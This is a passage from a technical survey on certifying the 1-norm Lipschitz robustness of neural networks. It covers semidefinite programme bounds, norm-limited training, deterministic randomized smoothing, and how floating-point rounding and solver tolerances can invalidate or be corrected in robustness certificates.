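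A small change turns this into a bound on the 1-norm of the output. We replace −I in the last block with −diag(τ), where τ contains one positive unknown per output, and minimise ½(ρ + Στ_i). The matrix condition then proves that Σ Δg_i²/τ_i ≤ ρ‖Δu‖_2², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖Δg‖_1 ≤ √(ρ · Στ_i) · ‖Δu‖_2 ≤ ½(ρ + Στ_i) · ‖Δu‖_2.

For the example network with a tolerance of 0.1, the result is again 3.56. Unlike Theorem 7, this programme certifies a gain with no offset.

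Redesign is harder when the input is measured in the 1-norm. The exact value for the example network came from solving one SDP per input, each with its own multipliers. In a redesign, all these SDPs would have to share the same weights, but a separate substitution Y = TΨ for each input does not guarantee this. Using one set of hidden-unit multipliers for all inputs keeps the problem convex but may loosen the bound.

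### Where earlier 2-norm methods lost convexity

In the method of Pauli and colleagues, the difficulty comes from the training loss, which depends on the weights themselves. After the substitution, the weights are Ψ = T⁻¹Y, which is not linear in T and Y. The loss of a network with hidden layers is usually not convex in its weights anyway. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, Pauli and colleagues fix T in advance, usually by running LipSDP on an already trained network. This makes the gain condition linear in the weights, but a poor choice of T makes it unnecessarily strict.

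Ul Abdeen and colleagues avoid fixing T. They rewrite the network so that its activations have slopes between −1 and 1, then use a Schur complement and a substitution to obtain a 2-norm condition that is linear in all its unknowns. Their training problem is still not convex because of the loss and an equation that links the new unknowns to the original weights. They alternate between improving the loss and solving an SDP, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

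Theorem 7 avoids this difficulty by replacing the training loss with limits on individual weights. Drummond and colleagues attribute their method's convexity to this change and the use of the 1-norm. The 2-norm programme above is convex with the weight limits alone.

Drummond and colleagues' reduced-order synthesis (2021), which approximates a large network with a smaller one, differs in that it uses no training loss. They make the squared output error linear with a Schur complement, but the constraints for the hidden units still contain products of multipliers and unknown weights. If two different multipliers T_1 and T_2 act on the same weights Ψ, a single substitution cannot replace both T_1Ψ and T_2Ψ. They therefore tie the multipliers together so that one new unknown is enough, and they obtain only locally optimal networks.

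Some constraints that would tighten Theorem 7's certificate would also create the same difficulty. The theorem uses one multiplier per hidden unit and one per output, so every weight appears in only one product. Adding the link Δg = a − b, suggested earlier, would multiply the output weights by a second set of multipliers. The corresponding link for the inputs contains no weights, so we could add it without losing convexity.

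The closest later work among the sources discussed here is the 2025 method of ul Abdeen and colleagues, which uses the 2-norm. ML Anthology's *Drummond, Ross*, an index page for the 1-norm paper's first author, lists five papers up to 2024, none of them a sequel. The page does not list papers by other researchers who may have used the method.

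## Training and smoothing for a known 1-norm gain

Redesign by semidefinite programme starts from a finished network. Two other methods produce a small 1-norm gain by construction. Norm-limited training keeps the 1-norm of every weight matrix below a chosen limit, which also limits K*, the product of those norms. Smoothing averages a classifier's scores over many altered copies of the input, which limits the gain however steep the original classifier is.

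### Capping the column sums

In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) train with ordinary gradient steps and correct the weights after each step. If the largest column sum of a weight matrix W exceeds a limit c, they multiply W by c/‖W‖_1. With d weight matrices, K* is then at most c^d.

In the example network, W has column sums of 3 and 1. With c = 2, the correction multiplies every entry by 2/3, giving the rows (4/3, 0) and (2/3, 2/3). The second column shrinks too, although its sum was already below the limit. Gouk and colleagues describe the result as the closest matrix within the limit, measuring distance by the matrix 1-norm, but other matrices are equally close. For example, shrinking only the first column, to (4/3, 2/3), also changes W by 1 in that norm.

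The matrix of a convolutional layer is very large, but it repeats the same few filter weights. Gouk and colleagues compute its 1-norm by adding up the absolute values of all the filter weights applied to each input channel and taking the largest total. They also limit batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values and rescales them by a learned factor, because a large factor would raise the gain again.

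The correction reads each weight once per step, and Gouk and colleagues expect it to add only a few percent to the training time. Their 2-norm version estimates the largest singular value iteratively, approaching it from below, and some layers ended up above their limit of 4. For a guaranteed bound they recommend the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, which they can compute exactly.

They wanted networks that perform better on new data, so they report accuracy on unaltered test images:

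| Data | No limit | 1-norm limit | Batch normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 88.4% | 88.9% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 56.1% | 57.8% | 64.2% | 69.3% |
| Street View house numbers | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.5% | 91.8% | 91.3% | 92.3% |

The limit helped a little on its own and more with batch normalisation. On ten tabular datasets, the 1-norm limit alone made no statistically significant difference.

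Gouk and colleagues report no certified accuracy, and some of their limits were far too loose for useful certificates. For the tabular data, they tried values of c from 5 to 50 on networks with three weight matrices, so the guaranteed limit on the gain ranged from 125 to 125,000.

Rescaling alone does not enlarge a safe radius either. With c = 1, the correction divides both W and V of the example network by 3, which divides the outputs by 9. K* falls from 9 to 1 and the margin at (1, 1) falls from 4 to 4/9, so the radius that K* certifies stays at 0.44. Only the training steps between corrections can enlarge the radius, by finding weights that separate the classes better within the limit.

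### What norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent

A limit on every layer excludes some functions whose gain is within the overall limit. One example is the absolute value |x|, which has a gain of 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) credits Huster and colleagues with discovering that norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent this function. The paper discusses the result for the ∞-norm, but it also holds for the 1-norm.

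Suppose every weight matrix has a 1-norm of at most 1 and the single input changes by a small amount. The first matrix distributes this change over the hidden units, and the absolute values of the shares add up to at most the size of the change. A unit that is off loses its share. The slope can be 1 or −1 only if no share is lost, so every unit that receives a share, in every layer, must be on. The slope is then the product of the weight matrices, which is the same at every input, so it cannot be −1 at negative x and 1 at positive x.

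The same reasoning limits how much the Jacobians of a ReLU network at two inputs can differ. Each column of a Jacobian describes how a change in one input coordinate passes through the layers. A unit that is on at only one of the two inputs adds at most its share of the change, multiplied by the norms of the later layers, to the difference between the Jacobians. A unit that is on at both inputs passes on the same change in both cases, so any difference arises in later layers, where the argument repeats. The shares add up without overlap in the 1-norm, so corresponding columns of the two Jacobians differ by at most K*, however many layers the network has.

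The slopes of |x| differ by 2, so any ReLU network that computes it has a K* of at least 2. A ReLU network with K* = 1 can compute no multiple of |x| steeper than |x|/2. In the example network, the first column of the Jacobian is (2, 0) where only the first unit is on and (−2, 1) where only the second is on. The difference between these columns has a 1-norm of 4 + 1 = 5, so no ReLU network that computes the same function can have a K* below 5, even though the gain is 3. Multiplying the second row of W by 3 and dividing the second column of V by 3 gives K* = 5 without changing the function.

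This limit also helps to explain an experiment by Gouk and colleagues. They trained networks with two hidden layers on points from sin(x) + cos(19x)/5 between −5 and 5. With c = 1, the networks did not even follow the sin(x) part, although its slope never exceeds 1. Gouk and colleagues presume the optimisation was responsible. But in the 1-norm version, no training could have produced a close fit. The sine rises by 2 between −π/2 and π/2 and falls by 2 between π/2 and 3π/2, a total of 4. The network's slopes lie in an interval of length 1, so its rise and fall over the same stretches total at most π. It must therefore miss the sine by at least (4 − π)/4 ≈ 0.21 somewhere.

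Anil, Lucas and Grosse addressed the problem with GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within each group of units. With groups of two, GroupSort is the MaxMin activation from the discussion of exact computation. Sorting can move changes to other units but never discards them. To represent |x|, the first layer computes (x/2, −x/2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/2, −|x|/2), and output weights of 1 and −1 give |x|. Both weight matrices have a 1-norm of 1, so K* equals the true gain.

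Zhang and colleagues prove stronger limits for the ∞-norm, which hold for every activation with a gain of at most 1 that acts on each unit separately:

- A norm-limited network that approximates the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1 has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) somewhere. The constant 1/2 already achieves an error of 1/2.
- For logical OR, where the inputs are zeros and ones and the label is 1 if any input is 1, there is a dataset on which no such network certifies a radius above 1/(2d) at every point. A radius of 1/2 is possible with other functions of the same gain.

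Neither limit applies to the 1-norm. The larger of two inputs is ½(x_1 + x_2) + ½|x_1 − x_2|. A network with hidden weight rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), absolute-value activation and output weights (1, 1) computes it exactly, and both weight matrices have a 1-norm of 1. For OR, a linear classifier can use the two scores s/2 − 1/4 and 1/4 − s/2, where s is the sum of the inputs. Their joint 1-norm gain is 1, and the margin is at least 1/2 at every data point, so the classifier certifies a radius of 1/2 for any number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the corresponding ∞-norm limit is 0.005.

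Zhang and colleagues also prove, again for the ∞-norm, that MaxMin networks need a number of layers proportional to d to represent certain functions of d inputs. They also measure ∞-norm robustness in their experiments with SortNet, which generalises GroupSort. They note that most earlier norm-limited networks handle only the 2-norm.

### Averaging over split inputs

Smoothing starts with a base classifier that gives each class a score between 0 and 1. Often the score is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The smoothed classifier averages these scores over randomly altered copies of the input and picks the class with the highest average.

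Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that averaging each score over independent noise added to every pixel, uniform between −λ and λ, gives the averaged score a 1-norm gain of at most 1/(2λ). Computing this average exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Yang and colleagues (2020) estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and their certificates hold with 99.9% probability.

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, found a kind of noise that allows an exact average. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For λ of at least 1/2, they build each altered copy as follows:

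1. For every pixel i, draw a split point s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s_i is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two parts. Replace the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it.
3. If s_i is 1 or more, replace the value with 1/2, whatever it was.

For smaller λ, they add further split points at intervals of 2λ.

When two images x and x′ use the same split point s_i for pixel i, the pixel's replacement values differ only if s_i falls between x_i and x′_i, which has probability |x_i − x′_i|/(2λ). The probability that the replacement values differ for at least one pixel is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖x − x′‖_1/(2λ). If none differ, the base classifier receives the same input and returns the same scores; otherwise, each score can change by at most 1. Each averaged score therefore changes by at most ‖x − x′‖_1/(2λ).

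Suppose there is one pixel with value x, λ = 1/2, and the base classifier returns 1 for values above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its score jumps at 1/2, so it has no finite gain. The replacement value is above 1/2 exactly when the pixel lies above the split point, which happens with probability x. The averaged score is therefore x, which has a gain of exactly 1 = 1/(2λ). Levine and Feizi prove that for every λ, some base classifier attains the gain bound, so the bound cannot be improved.

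The proof requires each split point to be uniformly distributed, but the split points of different pixels can depend on each other, so Levine and Feizi derive them all from a single number s. They fix an offset v_i for each pixel when they train the classifier, and set its split point s_i to s + v_i, wrapping around at 2λ. Stored images have only q + 1 brightness levels, usually with q = 255, so only 2λq positions of s need checking. Running the base classifier once for each position gives the exact average, so the certificate holds with certainty.

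The offsets prevent the pixels from losing their information all at once. If every pixel had the same split point and λ were 6, 11/12 of the altered copies would be uniformly grey.

Additive noise does not allow the same shortcut. In an example from Levine and Feizi, λ = 1/2 and two pixels receive the same noise value. The base classifier returns 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Shared noise leaves this difference unchanged, so the averaged score is 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). The input changes by 0.4 in 1-norm, so a gain of 1 would allow the score to change by at most 0.4, but it changes by 1.

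### From votes to a radius

An input change of total size r lowers the winner's average by at most r/(2λ) and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount. If the gap between them is g, the winner stays ahead as long as r is below λg.

With λ = 6 and q = 255, there are 3,060 altered copies. Suppose 70% of them vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up. The gap is 0.6, and the certified radius is 6 · 0.6 = 3.6. Yang and colleagues estimate only the winner's share and assume that all remaining votes go to a single rival. Even if their estimate were exactly 70%, their gap would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and their radius would be 6 · 0.4 = 2.4. If the winner has half the votes or fewer, their method gives no certificate.

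Levine and Feizi compared the two methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels and two training methods, so different rows can come from different classifiers:

| 1-norm radius | Uniform noise | Splitting noise | Splitting noise, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 63.1% | 77.9% |
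| 2 | 47.1% | 51.3% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 36.5% | 55.0% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A radius of 4 allows four of them to change from minimum to maximum, or 1,020 of them to change by one brightness level each. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

At moderate noise levels, most of the improvement came from computing the average exactly. At high levels, splitting noise helped mainly because it gives every pixel without information the same value, 1/2. Additive noise spreads such pixels over a wide range of values, which the base classifier has to learn to ignore. Levine and Feizi also tested 500 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at three noise levels, and splitting noise again certified more of them than uniform noise. These were the best 1-norm results at the time.

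### Later results

An attacker who alters an image still has to produce valid pixel values. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) derived new certificates that take this into account. They report significantly better certified robustness without changing the classifier or the noise.

Independent uniform noise shows why the limits on pixel values can help. The average changes by at most the probability 1 − Π(1 − |δ_i|/(2λ)), where δ_i is the change in pixel i. For λ = 6 and a total change of 4, this probability would be largest, at 4/12 ≈ 0.333, if one pixel took the whole change. Because no pixel can change by more than 1, the worst valid attack changes four pixels by 1 each, which lowers the probability to 1 − (11/12)⁴ ≈ 0.294. Certifying a radius of 4 then requires a gap of 0.59 between the averages instead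 of 0.67.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to make smoothing faster. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers. Their radii are in the 2-norm, so their accuracies can't be compared with those in the table above.

Lin and colleagues get the speedup by running the classifier once, instead of on noisy copies of the image, and treating all layers but the last as linear around the image. From this they compute an approximate distribution of the class probabilities under noise, and draw samples from it. Their confidence interval accounts for the limited number of samples, but not for the difference between the approximate distribution and the true one. That difference can be large, because a network that is flat around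 an image but changes steeply a short distance away has the same Jacobian at the image as a constant network. Lin and colleagues say they justify the certificates theoretically, but a full proof would have to bound this error, and without such a bound the radii are only estimates.

### Cost, scale and the whole output vector

A norm-limited network needs one evaluation per certified input. Brau and colleagues point out that no other family of certified methods needs as little computation at the time of use. Deterministic smoothing with λ = 6 needs 3,060 evaluations, a number proportional to λ. On CIFAR-10 at the highest noise level, Levine and Feizi measured 0.41 seconds per image for deterministic smoothing on one graphics card, compared with 13.44 seconds for smoothing with 100,000 random copies. The smoothed classifier needs these evaluations even for a prediction without a certificate,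 because the certificate applies to the averaged scores, not to the base classifier.

Smoothing works with much larger networks, because the only property of the base classifier that the proof uses is the range of its scores. In 2023, Voracek and Hein still described it as the only certification technique that scales directly to ImageNet. But the base classifier needs suitable training. Lin and colleagues show that the certified accuracy of ordinary 2-norm smoothing drops sharply if the base classifier was not trained on noisy images.

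The two methods also bound different quantities. K* bounds the 1-norm change of the whole output vector, while 1/(2λ) bounds the change of one class score. Luo and colleagues prove that the 1-norm gain of several outputs combined is at most the sum of their separate gains. For C classes, this gives C/(2λ). With 1,000 classes and λ = 6, the bound on the whole vector is about 83, even though each score has a gain of at most 1/12.

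For votes, a much better bound follows from Levine and Feizi's proof. If the base classifier's output vector never changes by more than D in the 1-norm, the averaged vector has a gain of at most D/(2λ), because the probability that the two images differ after splitting is at most ‖x − x′‖_1/(2λ). Changing a vote lowers one class's entry by 1 and raises another's by 1, so D is 2 and the gain is at most 1/λ for any number of classes. With λ = 6, the bound is 0.17 instead of 83. The margin rule then gives the radius λg again. If the scores can all rise or fall together, D can be as large as C, and the bound of C/(2λ) cannot be improved in general.

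The same formula applies to networks that are not classifiers. The model predictive controller in the redesign experiment plans ten actions, each between −10 and 10, so D is 200. If its state variables came from sensors with a fixed number of levels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, smoothing would give the ten planned actions a joint 1-norm gain of at most 100/λ, with no offset. But averaging the plans would produce a new controller, which might no longer control the system well despite the bound on its gain.

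## Rounding errors and solver tolerances

All the bounds so far are proved for real numbers, but a computer stores each number with finitely many binary digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. The common formats float16, float32 and float64 keep 11, 24 and 53 significant binary digits. Rounding to the nearest number in the format causes a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻¹¹, 2⁻²⁴ or 2⁻⁵³ respectively.

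Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding errors can invalidate a certificate both in the program that computes it and in the network when it runs.

A small example shows the second problem. In exact arithmetic, the function g(x) = (x + 2048) − 2048 equals x and has a gain of 1. Just above 2048, neighbouring float16 numbers are 2 apart. At x = 1, the sum 2049 rounds to 2048, so a float16 program returns 0. At the next float16 number above 1, the sum rounds to 2050 and the program returns 2. The input has changed by about 0.001 and the output by 2.

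A larger gain does not solve the problem, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs however close they are. The three-number bound can still describe such a program. If rounding moves the output vector by at most E in the 1-norm, and the exact network has gain L, then two computed outputs differ by at most 2E + L‖u1 − u2‖_1. The offset, which had no clear purpose for networks in exact arithmetic, is γ = 2E here and accounts for the rounding error.

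### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, removed rounding from the certifier's own computation by writing the certifier in Dafny, which compiles real numbers to exact fractions. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification.

The certifier uses the 2-norm. It first bounds how fast the difference between each pair of scores can change, then compares these bounds with the margins of each output. Tobler and colleagues proved that the computed bounds are never too small, and that whenever the certifier accepts an output, every input within the radius gives the same class. The proof assumes some standard facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of the matrix 2-norm. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases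 and assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic.

Most of the running time is spent computing matrix 2-norms. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so it cannot certify an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M by MᵀM, squaring the 2-norm each time. After n steps, they bound the 2-norm of the result by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then take the 2ⁿ-th root to get a bound for the original matrix. With enough steps, the overestimate becomes negligible.

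| Data | Hidden layers | 2-norm radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to bound the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 of 128 units | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 256, then 11 of 128 | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 512, 256, then 6 of 128 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The program computes the gain bounds once per network. After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds.

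The effort of a formal proof is easier to justify in light of the faults that Tobler and colleagues found in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues:

- It accepted any output whose scores are all equal, at any radius. The example network returns (0, 0) wherever both hidden units are off.
- Rounding gave it a gain of zero for networks with extremely small weights.
- To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to a norm, which made the computed gain too small for layers with small weights.

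Tobler and colleagues exploited the last fault by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubling those of the next, which leaves the true gain essentially unchanged. The faulty program then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

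### Counterexamples in floating point

The Dafny proof leaves open whether rounding inside the network can break a certificate. One might expect the certifier's caution to absorb such small errors, since it overestimates the gain. Murray tested this on the same three networks. He searched for pairs of inputs that the running network classifies differently, although the verified certifier accepts the first input at a radius that includes the second. The search starts at a test image, crosses the decision boundary with a standard attack, and then repeatedly halves the interval to close in on the boundary. He stopped after 30 pairs per network and format:

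| Format | Largest relative error of one rounding | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 · 10⁻⁴ | 4 · 10⁻⁴ to 9 · 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 6 · 10⁻⁸ | 4 · 10⁻⁸ to 2 · 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 1 · 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 · 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 · 10⁻¹⁵ |

The radii grow roughly in proportion to the rounding error. In float32 they are much smaller than any change of practical interest. A second search, restricted to real test images and the radii in the previous table, found no false certificate for the three networks.

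An attacker who chooses the weights can make rounding errors large enough to produce false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and adjusted the output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic the outputs would barely change. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and the rounding errors remain after the large numbers cancel. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier accepted 9,549 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another valid image within the radius that the network classifies differently. Similar changes gave 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

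The attack would work equally well against 1-norm certificates. Biases appear in neither K* nor the semidefinite programmes, so no bound of this kind can be used to tell the altered network from a harmless one.

### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

Murray keeps the gain of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately, layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error from earlier layers by about the layer's norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The calculation also checks that no number exceeds the largest one the format can store.

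Let E_x be the resulting bound on the margin's rounding error at the input x, and E_ball the bound for all inputs within ε of x. The certificate holds if

computed margin − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

The rounding error counts twice because the gain applies only to exact margins. The proof must therefore account for the difference between the computed and exact margins both at x and at the altered input.

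Murray works in the 2-norm, but the argument carries over to the 1-norm. When a computer adds up n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. In the example network, each layer adds up two products. Applying the rule to both layers bounds the 1-norm of the output error by

((1 + u)⁴ − 1) · K3 · ‖x‖_1 ≈ 4u · 5 · ‖x‖_1,

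where K3 = 5 is the bound computed from absolute weights. At (1, 1), with a margin of 4 and a gain of 3, the condition becomes

4 − 3ε − 20u·(4 + ε) > 0.

In float32 the safe radius falls from 4/3 by about two millionths. In float16 it falls to 1.32.

The error bound grows with the size of the input, so an offset γ = 2E can cover rounding errors only for inputs in a bounded region. The set U in Definition 2 limits the distance between the two inputs but not their size.

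Murray measured the cost of the correction in float32. The middle column uses worst-case bounds on the rounding error. For the last column, he also ran each network in float64 to measure how large its errors and hidden values really are:

| Data | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, corrected | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
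| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task rather than the size of the network, since the 62-class network has the same hidden layers and loses about one percentage point. CIFAR-10 inputs are long vectors and the radius is small, so the rounding error is large compared with the change the certificate covers.

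The corrected check rejected every counterexample and certified nothing for the networks with huge biases. It also certified nothing in float16. With 784 inputs, the error bound for the first layer alone is (1 + 2⁻¹¹)⁷⁸⁴ − 1, or 47% of the sum of absolute products. This bound assumes the worst case, in which all the rounding errors add up in the same direction, so float16 networks may still be robust at these radii even though this method cannot certify them.

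ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost more of its certified accuracy than Murray's method on four of the five image tasks, even though Murray ran it in a setting that favours it by undercounting float32 errors. ERAN kept 99.6% of its certified accuracy on MNIST but between 1% and 70% on the others, while Murray's method with measurements kept at least 98% on four tasks and 77% on CIFAR-10. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding at every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound. It also certifies a different region, an ∞-norm box inside the 2-norm ball.

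Murray also cut the time to compute the norms for CIFAR-10 from hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven bound on its rounding error. He checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that implements it. The theory assumes standard rounding, but some software, such as TensorFlow, replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero. An extension of the theory covers this case but has no machine-checked proof.

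### Checking the output of a semidefinite solver

A semidefinite programme has an additional problem, because its certificate requires a matrix M with no positive eigenvalue and a numerical solver meets this condition only up to a tolerance. At the smallest γ, the largest eigenvalue is exactly zero, so a small error can make it positive in the returned solution. *Optimization on linear matrix inequalities for polynomial systems control* (2013) notes that such solvers cannot guarantee the quality of their output in advance. A certificate therefore needs a separate check afterwards. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) explains that this check can start from an approximate solution produced by any solver.

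For the 1-norm programme, the check can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the multipliers at the values the solver returned, and replace any slightly negative ones with zero. After a redesign, also fix the new weights as the network will store them, because dividing Y by T rounds them.
2. Build M from these fixed numbers, either exactly or with proven limits on the error of each entry.
3. Find a number μ ≥ 0 and prove that no eigenvalue of M exceeds it.
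4. Raise γ by μP, where P is an upper bound on ‖p‖_2² over all allowed pairs of inputs.

The last step works because pᵀMp is at most μ‖p‖_2². The original proof requires pᵀMp to be at most zero, so allowing it to reach μP adds at most μP to the bound on ‖Δg‖_1. Raising γ alone may not make M negative semidefinite, because γ appears in only one diagonal entry and cannot remove a positive eigenvalue that arises elsewhere.

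The single ReLU unit with a budget of 1 has a true cap of γ = 1. If the solver returns γ = 0.9999 with the best multipliers, the cap is too low, and the largest eigenvalue of M is about 0.000067. The vector p contains a, b, Δz, Δu and the constant 1, and its squared length is at most 4. Rounding the eigenvalue up to 0.00007 and adding four times that to γ gives 1.00018, which is a valid cap.

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) uses the same kind of correction. It scales every activation between −1 and 1, which gives a simple limit on the length of the vector, so any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. In an unscaled deep network, P can be large. If P is 10¹², even μ = 10⁻⁸ adds 10,000 to γ. It is then better to solve the programme again and require all eigenvalues to be clearly below zero, so that the check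 succeeds with μ = 0.

An ordinary eigenvalue routine cannot supply μ, because its result is also approximate. *Verification of Positive Definiteness* (Rump, 2006) gives a rigorous test based on the Cholesky decomposition, which writes a symmetric matrix A as RᵀR with R triangular. In exact arithmetic, the decomposition fails if A has a negative eigenvalue, because it requires the square root of a negative number. Rounding can hide this failure only if the negative eigenvalue is very close to zero. Rump proves that if the decomposition of an n × n matrix succeeds in float64, every eigenvalue of A is above about −(n + 1)·2⁻⁵³ times the sum of A's diagonal entries, ignoring a tiny term for underflow.

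We therefore set A = μI − M, subtract slightly more than this amount from each diagonal entry, and run the decomposition. If it finishes, all eigenvalues of A are positive, so those of M lie below μ. For the 47 × 47 matrix in the controller redesign, we would subtract only about 5 · 10⁻¹² if the diagonal sum were 1,000. If M's entries are known only within limits, we also subtract a bound on the 2-norm of the possible error.

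According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), Roux formally proved a rounding bound of this kind and used it in a check of positive definiteness. *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) avoids rounding analysis. To prove that a matrix A is positive definite, it uses a floating-point Cholesky decomposition only to choose a triangular integer matrix B. It then checks in exact integer arithmetic that B has no zero on its diagonal and that each diagonal entry of BABᵀ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. These conditions prove that A is positive definite, so a poor choice of B can make the check fail but cannot lead to a false proof.

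Xu and Sivaranjani also check their matrix constraint after the solver runs on each layer. If the constraint fails, they switch to a simpler version of their method, ending with the closed formula if necessary. This check catches solver failures, but a proof also requires controlling the check's own rounding error.

### Rounding column sums upwards

Column sums need much less work. For the example network, computing K3 = 5 takes only a few additions and multiplications of small integers. Even float16 stores these integers exactly, so the result has no rounding error.

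With other weights, the operations would round, but we can round every result up. All the numbers are non-negative, so increasing an intermediate result cannot decrease the final one, and the computed value cannot fall below the true K3. On a processor that rounds to the nearest number, we can instead multiply the final result by a factor slightly above 1 + 3u, which is enough because the longest chain of operations here is an addition, a multiplication and another addition. This factor would turn 5 into 5.0000009 in float32 and 5.008 in float16.

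K1 and K4 need slightly more care because they multiply matrices that can have negative entries. Rounding a negative entry upwards makes its absolute value smaller, so we have to bound each entry from above and below and keep the larger absolute value.

Exact fractions are also practical for K3, which uses each weight in one multiplication and about one addition. The CIFAR-10 network that took Tobler and colleagues 19 hours has about 1.8 million weights, so K3 needs about 1.8 million multiplications, whereas a single step of Gram iteration on the network's first layer takes over two billion.
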